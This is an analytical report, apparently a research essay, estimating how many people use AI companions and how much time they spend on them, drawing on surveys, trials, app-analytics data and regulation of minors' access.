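A video companion usually runs several programs in sequence. One turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, a third program reads the reply aloud, and a video model generates a face to match the sound. Early video models redrew only the mouth, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field. Later ones added expressions and head movements, and some can now generate hand gestures from a single picture. In a live call, the video must also arrive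 steadily, with little delay, and stay in sync with the voice.

An avatar's face must also keep moving while the user is talking. *AVTR-1* (2026), which presents an open system for live avatars, distinguishes two delays that users notice: how long the avatar takes to answer and how long it keeps talking after the user interrupts.

AI companions that speak still answer more slowly than people, who usually reply to each other within a fraction of a second. *Runway Characters* (2026) describes a live avatar system from Runway, an AI video company. The median wait between the end of the user's speech and the start of the avatar's reply was 2.13 seconds, and one reply in ten took 3 seconds or more. Generating the video accounted for only about half a second of the wait, so a voice-only companion would not be much quicker.

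Video is also expensive. Runway's system needs four high-end data-centre chips to produce 24 frames a second. Fora Soft, a company that builds live avatars, puts list prices in October 2026 at $0.09 a minute for a face alone and up to $0.35 for a full conversation. It estimates the computing cost of a custom system at roughly $0.06 to $0.12 a minute. At that computing cost, someone who talked to a companion for half an hour a day would use $54 to $108 of computing a month, and a $20 subscription would cover only 6 to 11 minutes a day. The most devoted users would therefore be the most expensive to provide with live video. Costs could fall quickly, though. The system in *AVTR-1* already runs in real time on consumer graphics cards, so a person with a gaming computer could run it at home.

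A cheaper but less realistic approach is to animate a character as a video game does. Replika shows its character as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate, and xAI's companions in the Grok app, such as Ani, are animated characters with voices. Character.AI worked on more realistic video. In April 2025 it began a closed test of AvatarFX, which turns a still picture into a clip of a character speaking or singing (ETCentric, *Character.AI Introduces New Video Generator in Closed Beta*). *TalkingMachines* (Low and Wang, 2025) then presented the company's 18-billion-parameter model, which animates a character live from the sound of its voice. The model was still a research project when Character.AI announced it.

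No published trial seems to have tested whether giving a companion a face makes people use it more, or for longer. The best available evidence is indirect. Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most popular dedicated companion apps and found features such as synthetic voices, image generation and video calls. Yet even Character.AI reaches only 2% to 3% of American adults, while many more confide in ChatGPT, mostly in text. So the lack of a face is probably not what keeps most people away. Realistic live video might do better than game-like characters, but people don't always want to see a face when they talk, as AT&T found with its Picturephone.

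### Voice and memory

The evidence on voice is much better. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the expressive-voice group 6.16. The expressive voice increased time spent by 42% compared with text.

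That is a large effect, but the researchers had told everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The text group averaged less than that and the expressive-voice group only slightly more, so voice may just have made the task easier to complete. Minutes are also an imperfect measure of how much people said, since hearing a reply takes longer than reading it, while typing takes longer than speaking. The expressive version also differed from the neutral one in what it said, so tone may not explain the extra 36 seconds.

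The choice of topic also mattered, though about half as much. Participants who could discuss anything averaged 6.02 minutes a day, compared with 5.12 for those given a personal topic each day. Because participants were following instructions, the trial cannot show whether voice would make people more likely to start using a companion or less likely to quit.

People's conversations with AI seem to be more emotional by voice than by text. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, in about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. Most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But these users chose voice themselves, and people who want to talk about their feelings may prefer to do so aloud.

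A comparison of ChatGPT's two voice modes at the time supports that explanation. The older mode converted speech to text and back, while the newer one processed speech directly and could respond in real time. Emotional cues were slightly less common in the newer mode, but they should have been more common if a realistic voice made people open up. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have got used to the newer mode, which is possible, but the result gives little reason to expect that better voices would lead to more companionship.

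Most chatbot users don't use voice much. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, Enock and Margetts found that 86.6% got replies mainly as text, 1% mainly as voice and 11.8% about equally in both. ChatGPT had offered voice for more than two years by the time of their survey in December 2025, so making voice available is not enough to make it popular. But most of these people were using chatbots for practical tasks, which are often easier in text, so the figures may understate the appeal of voice to people who want company.

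Memory seems more likely to affect churn, because someone who leaves a companion that remembers them has to start again with one that doesn't. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues gave half the participants a chatbot that could draw on summaries of earlier conversations. On a 100-point scale of whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, participants gave an average rating of 84 with memory and 33 without. But they did not find the chatbot with memory more engaging or likeable, and they rated it only 3 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend.

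Four weeks may be too short to test this, because losing a month of short conversations matters much less than losing several years of them. The trial also paid participants to come back, so its 91% completion rate can't be used to estimate churn among ordinary users.

### Companionship through a chatbot people already have

A general chatbot can become a companion without the user deciding to get one. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write a difficult email to their sister can go on to talk about her. They don't need to download another app or admit to wanting artificial company. If they stop confiding in the chatbot, they will probably keep using it for other things, which makes it easier to start again than if they had deleted a companion app like Replika.

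Plenty of people already turn to general-purpose AI for company or support. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, it was more common for this than dedicated companions, at 68% to 5%. Heavy users of AI were also 11 times as likely as others to have used it this way. Part of that difference must come from who becomes a heavy user, but we would also expect it if ordinary use sometimes turns into companionship.

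General use of AI has grown quickly, although perhaps not as quickly as polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos suggests. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

Epoch's March figure of 8% looks too low. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), based on a survey from only a few weeks earlier, found that 24% of adults said they used chatbots daily, including 16% who used them several times a day or almost constantly. Most of that 16% should have met Epoch's six-day test. NORC had already found 21% using AI daily for personal activities in November 2025. Epoch's August figure fits these polls much better, so at least some of the apparent jump probably comes from how the March poll measured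 use.

Slower growth is easier to believe. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that Pew's figures for chatbot use of any frequency rose from 33% to 49% of adults in two years. Epoch's next poll cannot settle the matter because Epoch began a monthly series with new wording in October 2026. The top answer is now "5 or more days", according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). The series should show future trends more clearly, since Epoch plans to repeat the same core questions each month.

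Even a real doubling of daily chatbot use would not double the share of adults who use chatbots for company. Suppose that 20% of adults use a chatbot every day and a tenth of them, or 2% of adults, use it for company. If daily use doubles to 40% but only one in 40 of the new users wants company, that share rises to 2.5%.

Many new users probably come to chatbots through work, since Rainie and Anderson found that growth in weekly use was especially striking among workers, people of colour and parents. Of the weekly users Enock and Margetts studied, 91% at least occasionally used chatbots for practical tasks, 31% for personal and emotional support, and 14% for role-play.

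In the same survey, the odds that a weekly user turned to a chatbot for emotional support also fell with age, by 26% per decade, so a 60-year-old's odds were about 40% of a 30-year-old's. If chatbots are now spreading to older people, as new technologies usually do, the share of users who want emotional support should fall.

Among weekly chatbot users, those with a degree had 86% higher odds of using chatbots for practical tasks, but they were no more likely than others to use them for emotional support. As chatbots spread beyond graduates, newcomers may use them less for practical tasks but be just as likely to confide in them.

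As more people use chatbots daily, the number who could use them daily for company rises too. But even if three-quarters of adults used chatbots every day, two-thirds of those users would have to want company from them every day for AI companionship to match Facebook, which half of adults use daily.

### Friendlier chatbots

General chatbots are also becoming more like companions. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in a continuing bond with the user. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year.

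A company can give most of its users a warmer chatbot by changing the default personality, whether or not they want one. Three-quarters of weekly users in Enock and Margetts's study said they did not change the tone of a chatbot's replies.

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to extremely friendly, and randomly assigned them to about 2,000 British adults. In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had come to like the cold versions more.

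Their wish for companionship did not fade in the same way. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warm versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely, out of 100, to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group that had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect a month later. Regular use of a friendly chatbot seems to create some demand for companionship, which would increase the number of people who eventually adopt AI companions or reduce the number who quit. But the effect is modest, and stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do after a paid study ends.

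Friendliness also appeals to people only up to a point. The moderately friendly version did best on engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship, and the friendliest version did worse. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than the moderate version, by about half a point on a rough conversion between the study's two scales. At the measured rate of increase, models would close that gap in about seven months. If the trend continued, typical models may already have passed the most appealing level, and making them even friendlier would reduce their appeal.

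### Legal and company limits

Most restrictions on AI companions so far aim to protect children. California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It allows minors to use companions, but if an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

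A federal bill went further. Gill explains in *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* that the GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, proposed to ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. It would also have made companies tell every user that a companion is not human. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they check companions for harm to children. Such an inquiry can make companies more cautious, even though it imposes no restrictions by itself.

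In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that also covered adults. They called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, intervention when users show signs of dependence, and a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship. Measures like these would mostly affect how long people use companions, because an adult can dismiss a reminder and carry on.

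Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, the clearest case of a company limiting use. No published figures seem to show how many of these teenagers gave up companions and how many moved to another service. Moving would have been easy, since Gill notes that OpenAI was introducing a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 18-year-olds at about the same time. A ban on one app can therefore sharply reduce that app's users while barely changing the number of teenagers who confide in a chatbot.

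Gill argues that a blanket ban is a blunt tool, partly because people are also vulnerable in early adulthood, when they leave school or home. Age limits therefore don't apply to many of the people most likely to want a companion.

The law could still affect adults by changing what companies offer. Character.AI cited possible legal liabilities as well as high costs when it filed for bankruptcy, and smaller developers have even less money for lawyers and age checks. If dedicated apps close, some of their users will quit and others will move to general chatbots. The companies behind those chatbots may then make them less friendly, since California's law could well cover them too. Most people keep the default tone, so this change would reach nearly everyone. It could slow adoption more than any reminder would, but there is no evidence yet that it has happened.

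Social media had spread much further than AI companions have before governments imposed strict age limits on it. The usual minimum age of 13 comes from a 1998 American privacy law, which predates the popular networks, and children could evade the limit by giving a false date of birth. Australia barred under-16s from the major platforms in December 2025, more than two decades after Friendster opened. By then about seven in ten American adults were using social media. Character.AI barred minors three years after it opened, when between 4% and 10% of American adults were using chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

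Early age limits would probably have slowed the adoption of social media more than they will slow that of AI companions. In late 2006, social networks were about as old as Character.AI was when it barred minors, and 55% of online teenagers used them, compared with only about one in nine adults. A strict ban on minors would have removed the group most likely to use the networks and given parents and older relatives less reason to join. Adults don't need teenagers to be on an app to find a companion there, so excluding minors should reduce adult use only slightly in the short run. The effect could be larger later if people who couldn't have a companion at 15 are less likely to want one at 30.

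## Whether young users will carry the habit into adulthood

Keeping minors off companion apps could reduce adult use later, but only if habits formed at 15 tend to last. A common argument for mass adoption makes the same assumption. It holds that young people use AI companions more than older people do and will keep using them as they age, so today's teenagers show what adults will do in 2040. Common Sense found that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion, so the argument starts from a high figure. But even if the habit lasts, generations replace each other too slowly to produce mass adoption by 2040.

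### Three reasons for an age gap

Young people might use companions more than older people do because of their stage of life. People in their teens and twenties leave home, change cities and break up with partners, and someone who talks to a chatbot through these changes may stop once life settles down. Companions may instead be spreading to all age groups, with young people adopting them first. Or people born since the late 1990s may differ from older generations in a lasting way, perhaps because they got used to confiding in software early. Statisticians call these age, period and cohort effects.

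If 12% of American adults under 30 and 4.5% of older adults use a companion daily in 2026, the three explanations lead to quite different forecasts for 2040.

| If the gap comes from | Under 30 in 2040 | Aged 30 to 43 in 2040 (most of the under-30s of 2026) | Aged 44 and over in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of life | 12% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| The young being early | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| A lasting difference between generations | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |

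A single survey fits all three rows equally well. Everyone who is 20 in 2026 was born in 2005 or 2006, so comparing age groups within that survey can't separate the effect of being 20 from the effect of being born in those years.

Repeating the survey with the same wording would rule out many possibilities. If daily use among people born around 2000 fell from 12% to 4.5% as they reached their late thirties, the habit clearly did not last. But some patterns would remain ambiguous however many surveys there were. For example, use might be 2 points lower for each extra decade of age in every survey, and rise by 2 points per decade at every age. Each generation might be keeping its own rate for life, with later generations starting higher. Or people might be losing interest as they age, while better products raise everyone's use by just enough to offset the decline. Both explanations fit the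 results of every survey, because a person's birth year is always the survey year minus their age.

Following the same people over time would help more, because researchers could see whether someone stops talking to a chatbot after moving in with a partner, at whatever age that happens. They could also compare 25-year-olds who have settled down with those who haven't.

Research described by PsyPost gives the life-stage explanation some indirect support. Older people tended to report less loneliness than younger ones, and the research attributes young adults' loneliness to rapid life changes and a lack of routine. If loneliness leads people to use AI companions, some of today's young users should stop as they get older. However, the same research found that people had the fewest friends between 45 and 60, so they may have other reasons to want company in middle age.

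### What surveys of young people have found

In 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey ran from 28 May to 21 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, while 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information.

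The study was mainly about friendship, according to Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital* page, and the 33% does not measure how often anyone used a companion. In the United States, the UK and Canada, only 20% of young people used AI of any kind at least once a day, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. So at most 20% of this age group in those countries used a companion daily, and the share is probably far lower, since most daily users presumably want help with coursework or a quick answer. Daily use of AI was higher in Japan and Italy, at about 35%, and in Brazil, at almost 40%.

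Across the 16 countries, 93% of these young people had a close friend whom they saw in person. Even if all of the other 7% had used AI as a companion, about four in five of the young people who had done so would still have such a friend. That counts against the idea that companions appeal only to isolated people, who would stop using them once they made friends. But the survey question was loose, so many of those counted as having used AI this way may just have been curious.

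Other findings suggest that young people still prefer human company. Век's *Исследование* (2026) reports that 68% of those with close online friends wanted more time with friends in person. Antipov also describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia in which talking to other students reduced students' loneliness by about 9%, compared with about 2% for talking to a chatbot. If chatbots relieve loneliness so little, people who use them for that purpose have a reason to stop.

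Two other surveys produced similar figures. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports research by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third of young people in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* summarises a survey by the British youth charity OnSide, in which 39% of respondents had turned to chatbots for advice, company or support, but only 6% trusted AI more than a real person. The surveys corroborate each other only weakly, because having a companion, having once used AI as one and having asked a chatbot for advice are different things.

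The Digital Wellness Lab ran a separate survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the teenagers used chatbots for various purposes, and counts "often" and "almost always" as frequent use.

| Teenagers who had used a chatbot | US | Brazil | France |
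|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots daily | 36% | 46% | 20% |
| First used one at least a year ago | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| Frequently socialise with chatbots for companionship | About 30% | 34% | About 14% |
| Frequently role-play with them | 31% | 44% | 17% |
| Agree that chatbots can serve as a friend | 38% | 48% | 21% |

These figures are high, but the survey excluded anyone who had never used a chatbot, and it recruited from online panels of people who had signed up to take surveys. Pew found that only 16% of all American teenagers used chatbots even for casual conversation. Leaving out non-users could explain about half of the gap between the two surveys, and the rest probably reflects who joins online panels and how they interpret "socialise".

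Bickham and colleagues suggest that teenagers may move from looking things up with chatbots to more personal uses as they gain experience. American and French teenagers searched for information at similar rates, but the Americans had been using chatbots for longer and were about twice as likely to socialise with them. If the suggestion were right, it would strengthen the case for mass adoption, because today's teenagers would grow more attached over time. But Brazilian teenagers don't fit the suggestion, because they had started later than the Americans and socialised with chatbots at least as often.

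Among American teenagers, 49% of daily chatbot users agreed that they had developed a close relationship with the chatbot they used most, compared with 17% of less frequent users. This could be because regular use creates attachment, or because teenagers who become attached use chatbots more.

The differences between countries are evidence against a fixed generational trait. Teenagers born in the same years were more than twice as likely to seek company from a chatbot in Brazil as in France. The difference must come from their surroundings, which can change as they grow up.

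### Where the gap falls among adults

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives results by age group from Pew's February 2026 survey of American adults. The gap between age groups is not always where a forecaster might expect it. The sixth row below is the share who use chatbots for companionship divided by the share who use them at all, so it is approximate.

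| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used chatbots, 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Use chatbots, 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Use them for companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Companionship, as a share of chatbot users | 11% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Use Character.AI | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
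| Expect AI to affect society negatively | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

Use of AI for companionship drops sharply at age 50, not at 30. The difference between the two age groups under 50, 7% and 6%, is well within sampling error. This fits poorly with the idea that companions appeal to people who have just left home, and with the idea that the youngest generation is unlike those before it. Use of AI for emotional support and use of Character.AI do fall after 30, so the case for a distinctive young generation is stronger there.

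Older people are less likely to seek companionship from chatbots partly because fewer of them use chatbots at all. Among all adults, those over 50 are about a quarter as likely as younger people to seek it, but among chatbot users they are about half as likely. If older people take up chatbots at the rate younger people have, the gap should narrow.

Young people seem mostly to have taken up chatbots in general earlier than older people, who are now following. Use rose in every age group between 2024 and 2026, and by 20 percentage points among people aged 30 to 49. Only about a tenth of that group can have been replaced in two years, as some people turned 30 and others turned 50. Even if those who left used chatbots no more than the 50-to-64 group did, their replacement would explain only about 3 of the 20 points. Apart from any effect of a change in the question's wording, the rest must come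 from people in their thirties and forties changing their habits.

Adults under 30 are also the most pessimistic age group. Among them, 48% expect AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 14% expect it to be positive, and they are the most likely to think it will be bad for them personally. Unfamiliarity can't be the reason, because they have heard the most about chatbots and are the most confident in using them. These figures undermine the idea that people who grow up with AI will be comfortable with it, though people can keep using what they disapprove of.

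### How much a change of generations can add

The argument from teenagers is easiest to judge with the numbers filled in. This example starts from AP-NORC's 6% for daily companionship and makes four assumptions:

- Adults under 30 are 20% of all adults, and 12% of them use AI for companionship daily.
- Of all other adults, 4.5% do.
- Each generation keeps its rate for life, and people who turn 18 after 2026 also use companions at the 12% rate.
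- By 2040, these high-use generations are 45% of adults.

The totals are:

- 2026: 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 4.5% = 6%
- 2040: 0.45 × 12% + 0.55 × 4.5% = 7.9%, or about 8%

Fourteen years of generational replacement adds two percentage points. If the age gap only reflected life stage, replacement would add nothing, as long as under-30s remained a fifth of adults. Even after everyone in the older generations has died, the total would be 12%, far short of the 30% that the median expert expects by 2040.

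The 12% rate for young adults is an assumption, not a poll result. It makes them nearly three times as likely as others to use companions daily, which is about the ratio Pew found for emotional support, though Pew's ratio for companionship itself is closer to two. The 12% may well be too high. Among British adults who had used AI for company or support, one in eight did so daily. If the same proportion of the 33% in Gallup's survey used a companion daily, the rate for 15- to 22-year-olds would be about 4%. Starting from a total of 3% instead of 6%, and halving both rates, gives a forecast of about 4% for 2040.

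People who turn 18 between 2026 and 2040 will make up roughly 24% of adults by 2040. If they used companions at twice the assumed rate, the share of all adults using one daily would reach about 11%. If all of them used a companion daily and other adults' use did not change, the share would be only 29%.

Adoption can therefore reach 30% by 2040 only if people who are already adults change their habits, or if almost all young people adopt companions. If the ratio between the generations' adoption rates stayed the same, both rates would have to rise nearly fourfold, to about 46% for the younger generations and 17% for the older ones.

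### Youth habits that lasted, and habits that didn't

Rates within generations can rise that much, as they did with social networking. In August 2006, 41% of American adults under 30 used social networks, compared with about 3.5% of those 30 and over. From those figures, the same calculation with the same population shares would have predicted that about 20% of adults would use them by 2020, but about 72% did.

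By 2013, when most of the teenagers of 2006 were in their early twenties, at least 84% of adults under 30 used social networks, so the argument that teenagers would keep the habit was right about young adults. But most of the growth came from older people. About half of people aged 50 to 64 used social networks by 2015, and hardly any of them had in 2006, when they were in their forties and early fifties.

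Anyone who expects AI companions to follow the same path has to explain why middle-aged people would start using them if their friends don't draw them in. Chatbots have been spreading among people in their thirties and forties without that influence, which is the most encouraging sign for a high forecast. But so far only a tenth of chatbot users in that age group seek companionship.

Video games are a less encouraging precedent, because near-universal use among teenagers did not lead to similar use among adults. In 2008, 97% of American teenagers played, compared with 53% of adults. By 2015 those teenagers were aged 19 to 24 and made up about a tenth of adults. If nearly all of them had kept playing, the adult figure should have risen by several points, other things being equal. Instead it fell to 49%. Question wording may account for the drop, and some people surely kept playing.

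Blogging faded among teenagers within a few years, and many later left Facebook for other platforms. They probably posted on social networks some of what they would once have written on blogs, so the wish to tell people about their lives may have outlasted blogging.

Teenagers who confide in a chatbot in 2026 might still want artificial company at 30 but get it from a product that doesn't exist yet. A forecast of overall AI companion use can allow for this if pollsters ask whether people talk to AI companions of any kind. If the question named Character.AI as its example, the results would show a decline as people moved to other products, even if just as many still used AI companions.

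Counting everyone who has ever tried something can make a temporary habit look permanent. Americans aged 30 to 49 are slightly more likely than those under 30 to have tried online dating, though few adults are using it at any one time. The 33% in Gallup's survey also includes anyone who has ever used AI as a companion, so a poll of the same generation in 2040 should find at least a third who have done so, even if all of them stopped in their early twenties.

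### Whether embarrassment is fading

Stigma could keep older people away from companions and persuade younger ones to drop them, but Bickham and colleagues think teenagers' discomfort with chatbots is declining. In their survey, 29% of American teenagers agreed that chatbots were "creepy" or freaked them out, compared with 35% in their lab's 2024 survey and 44% in a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute.

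In date order, those figures rise from 35% to 44% and then fall to 29%, which looks more like the result of surveying different people than a trend. The latest survey also included only teenagers who had used a chatbot, and those who find chatbots creepy are presumably less likely to have tried one. Besides, a teenager can be comfortable with ChatGPT and still think having an AI girlfriend is pathetic. A better test would be to ask people every year how they would regard a friend who had an AI partner.

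Approval of online dating rose while more people came to know a couple who had met that way. Young people are now quite likely to know somebody who has used AI for company, but they may not hear very good things about it. In Gallup's survey, users in most countries were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of users in Australia gave it a high rating, against 12% in Poland. Gault quotes the researchers' warning that people may expect different things from a chatbot than from a friend, so a user who gave a medium rating could still be satisfied, though such a rating is unlikely to change a sceptic's mind.

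American boys seem the least reluctant. In the survey by Bickham and colleagues, 46% of boys agreed that a chatbot can serve as a friend, compared with 33% of girls, and 39% frequently socialised with chatbots, compared with 24% of girls. If stigma weakens, it may weaken first among young men, and an average for the whole generation would partly hide the change.

Weaker stigma would also make people more willing to admit in polls that they use companions. Suppose 4% of adults use a companion every day but a quarter of them won't admit it, so a poll finds 3%. If those users later stop hiding it, the poll will show growth of a third with no new users. Older users may also be more reluctant than younger ones to admit use. If so, the true gap between generations is smaller than the surveys suggest, and generational replacement would add even less than the two points in the earlier example.

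## How much time people spend with AI companions

US adults spend an average of about 1.7 minutes a day on dedicated companion apps. The average mobile user worldwide spends more than 90 minutes a day on social media, according to industry estimates in 9to5Mac. But few adults spend close to 1.7 minutes a day on companion apps, because the average combines a large majority who never open one with a small group who may spend an hour or more.

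### Four ways to measure time

When researchers ask people how long they spend with an AI companion, faulty memory and embarrassment distort the answers, as they do in polls about whether people use one.

Time diaries are more reliable because one particular day is easier to remember than a typical one, and the activities have to add up to 24 hours. In the American Time Use Survey, which the US government has run since 2003, people go through the previous day and say what they were doing at each point. However, the survey has no separate category for AI companions, so an hour with Replika would probably be counted as leisure computer use. It also records only one main activity at a time, so it misses anyone who chats while watching television. Even with a category for companions, if 1% of adults used one on a given day, only about 80 of the roughly 8,000 people interviewed each year would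 report it.

Device logs record phone use as it happens, so they don't rely on people's memory. But they cover only people who have installed the tracking software, or whose parents have, and they often miss speech and anything done in a web browser.

Most published figures on AI companion use come from app analytics firms, mainly Sensor Tower. According to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026), the firm estimates hours from its own data and developers' data, and covers only Apple's and Google's app stores. That leaves out much of the activity in China, where people mostly use other stores.

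App estimates also leave out websites, which is a serious gap for general chatbots. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts time on generative AI websites at about 23 billion hours in the first quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 18 billion a quarter spent in the apps. The gap looks much smaller for companions. Sherwood News reports that 1.7 million Americans a month visited Character.AI's website between August and October 2025, averaging 26 visits a month at about 18 minutes per visit. That comes to about 40 million hours a quarter, equal to roughly 6% of the time Americans spent in companion apps.

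### American hours since early 2025

Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million in the first quarter of 2026, a rise of 22%, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by the trade site DatingNews. Over the same year, their estimated time on dating and social discovery apps fell from 330 million hours to 280 million.

All of the increase for companions came by the third quarter of 2025, when the firm's estimate was just over 715 million hours. The estimate for early 2026 is slightly lower, at 705 million hours, only because the quarter was shorter. The table converts the totals into daily averages, assuming 270 million adults. For early 2026, 705 million hours over 90 days is 470 million minutes a day, or 1.7 minutes per adult.

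| Quarter | Companion apps, hours | Minutes a day per adult | Dating and social discovery apps, hours | Minutes a day per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 580 million | 1.4 | 330 million | 0.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 715 million | 1.7 | – | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 705 million | 1.7 | 280 million | 0.7 |

DatingNews also claims that global time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with these flat American figures. It probably misread Sensor Tower's announcement, which says that time on *all* generative AI apps would more than double from a year earlier, from 17.2 billion hours to 36 billion, and gives no figure for companions.

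Both claims could still be true. If Americans accounted for a quarter of companion hours in early 2025, hours elsewhere would have had to rise by about 126%. That is possible, since people in some other countries seem to use companions heavily. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* reports that a quarter of South Korean teenagers spend an average of 2 hours and 45 minutes a day on a chatbot called zeta. That averages about 41 minutes a day across all South Korean teenagers.

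Most of the doubling in time spent on generative AI apps happened in 2025. Advanced Television's *AI moves mobile into next phase* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's total for that year as 48 billion hours. Subtracting 17.2 billion for the first half leaves about 31 billion for the second, so the 36 billion projected for early 2026 is a rise of only about 17% in six months, although Sensor Tower may have changed its list of apps between the two reports. Companion apps have grown more slowly than general chatbots. American companion hours were equivalent to about 7% of the world's generative AI app time in early 2025 and about 4% a year later.

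Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s may also have held down the American total. In the weeks before the ban took effect, the company had already limited these users to two hours a day or less, according to Fortune (2025). The total barely changed in the following quarter, which is consistent with adults making up for the lost hours or with teenagers moving to other companion apps.

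### From total hours to hours per user

The same total implies very different habits depending on how many people share it.

| Share of US adults who use companion apps | Number of users | Minutes a day per user |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 million | 87 |
| 3% | 8.1 million | 58 |
| 5% | 13.5 million | 35 |
| 10% | 27 million | 17 |

The 3% row matches the share of adults who use Character.AI in Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Counting people who use only other companion apps would raise the share and lower the minutes per user. Counting teenagers would do the same, because Sensor Tower's total includes their hours but the 3% covers only adults.

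Figures for Character.AI are mostly higher. Sensor Tower's *2024 AI Apps Market Insights* (2024) puts average use at over an hour and a half a day. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave a figure of 80 minutes, which The Decoder compares with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. Apptopia's *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* puts it at over two hours.

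Averages like these usually cover only the people who open an app on a given day, which makes them look much larger than the figures in the table. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 but only a little over 6 million daily users. If the daily users averaged 80 minutes, the average across all monthly users was about 24 minutes a day. The averages of 80 minutes for Character.AI and 95 for TikTok also don't show which app takes up more of the public's time, because they don't account for TikTok's far larger number of users.

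Sensor Tower's total of 470 million minutes a day for Americans is surprisingly large compared with the surveys. At 80 minutes each, 5.9 million Americans, or 2.2% of adults, would have to use companion apps every day to reach it. Surveys suggest that at most 1.5% of adults, and probably fewer than 1%, open a dedicated companion app daily. If 1% did, each would have to spend almost three hours a day. The American total is also nearly as large as the worldwide total for Character.AI, the best-known companion app, whose users spent about 480 million minutes a day on it.

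Teenagers explain part of this discrepancy, and surveys may miss some heavy users. Sensor Tower gave Character.AI and Talkie as examples of companion apps in 2024, but its 2026 announcement doesn't list the apps it counts. The category may also include apps for casual role-play or interactive stories, which could add many hours even if few of their users think they have a companion. The 1.7 minutes is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate the time adults spend on dedicated companion apps.

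It leaves out companionship on general chatbots, which probably adds little. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts ChatGPT use at about 215 minutes per user per month, or 7 minutes a day. Since 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, that is about 3 minutes a day per adult. In OpenAI's own analysis, 2.3% of messages were for companionship. If companionship takes up the same share of time, it adds about 4 seconds a day per adult. Even the highest estimate, 39.8%, adds only a little over a minute.

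Most people who turn to AI for company use general chatbots, but dedicated companion apps probably account for most of the hours. A poll of companion users and an estimate of the hours spent with companions may therefore largely describe different people.

### Most of the time belongs to a few users

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data collected between September 2024 and April 2025 by a parental monitoring app on the devices of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. About a third of them (2,072) had used a generative AI app.

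Those users averaged 2.37 minutes a day. Across the whole sample, including those who never used AI, the average was about 45 seconds. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day, while the heaviest averaged almost three hours. The young people spent 1.5 minutes on generative AI for every 100 minutes on social apps.

The paper's quartiles show that three-quarters of users averaged 0.84 minutes a day or less. Together, these users can account for at most about 11% of the total time. The other quarter, who were 8% of all the young people in the study, must account for at least about 89%.

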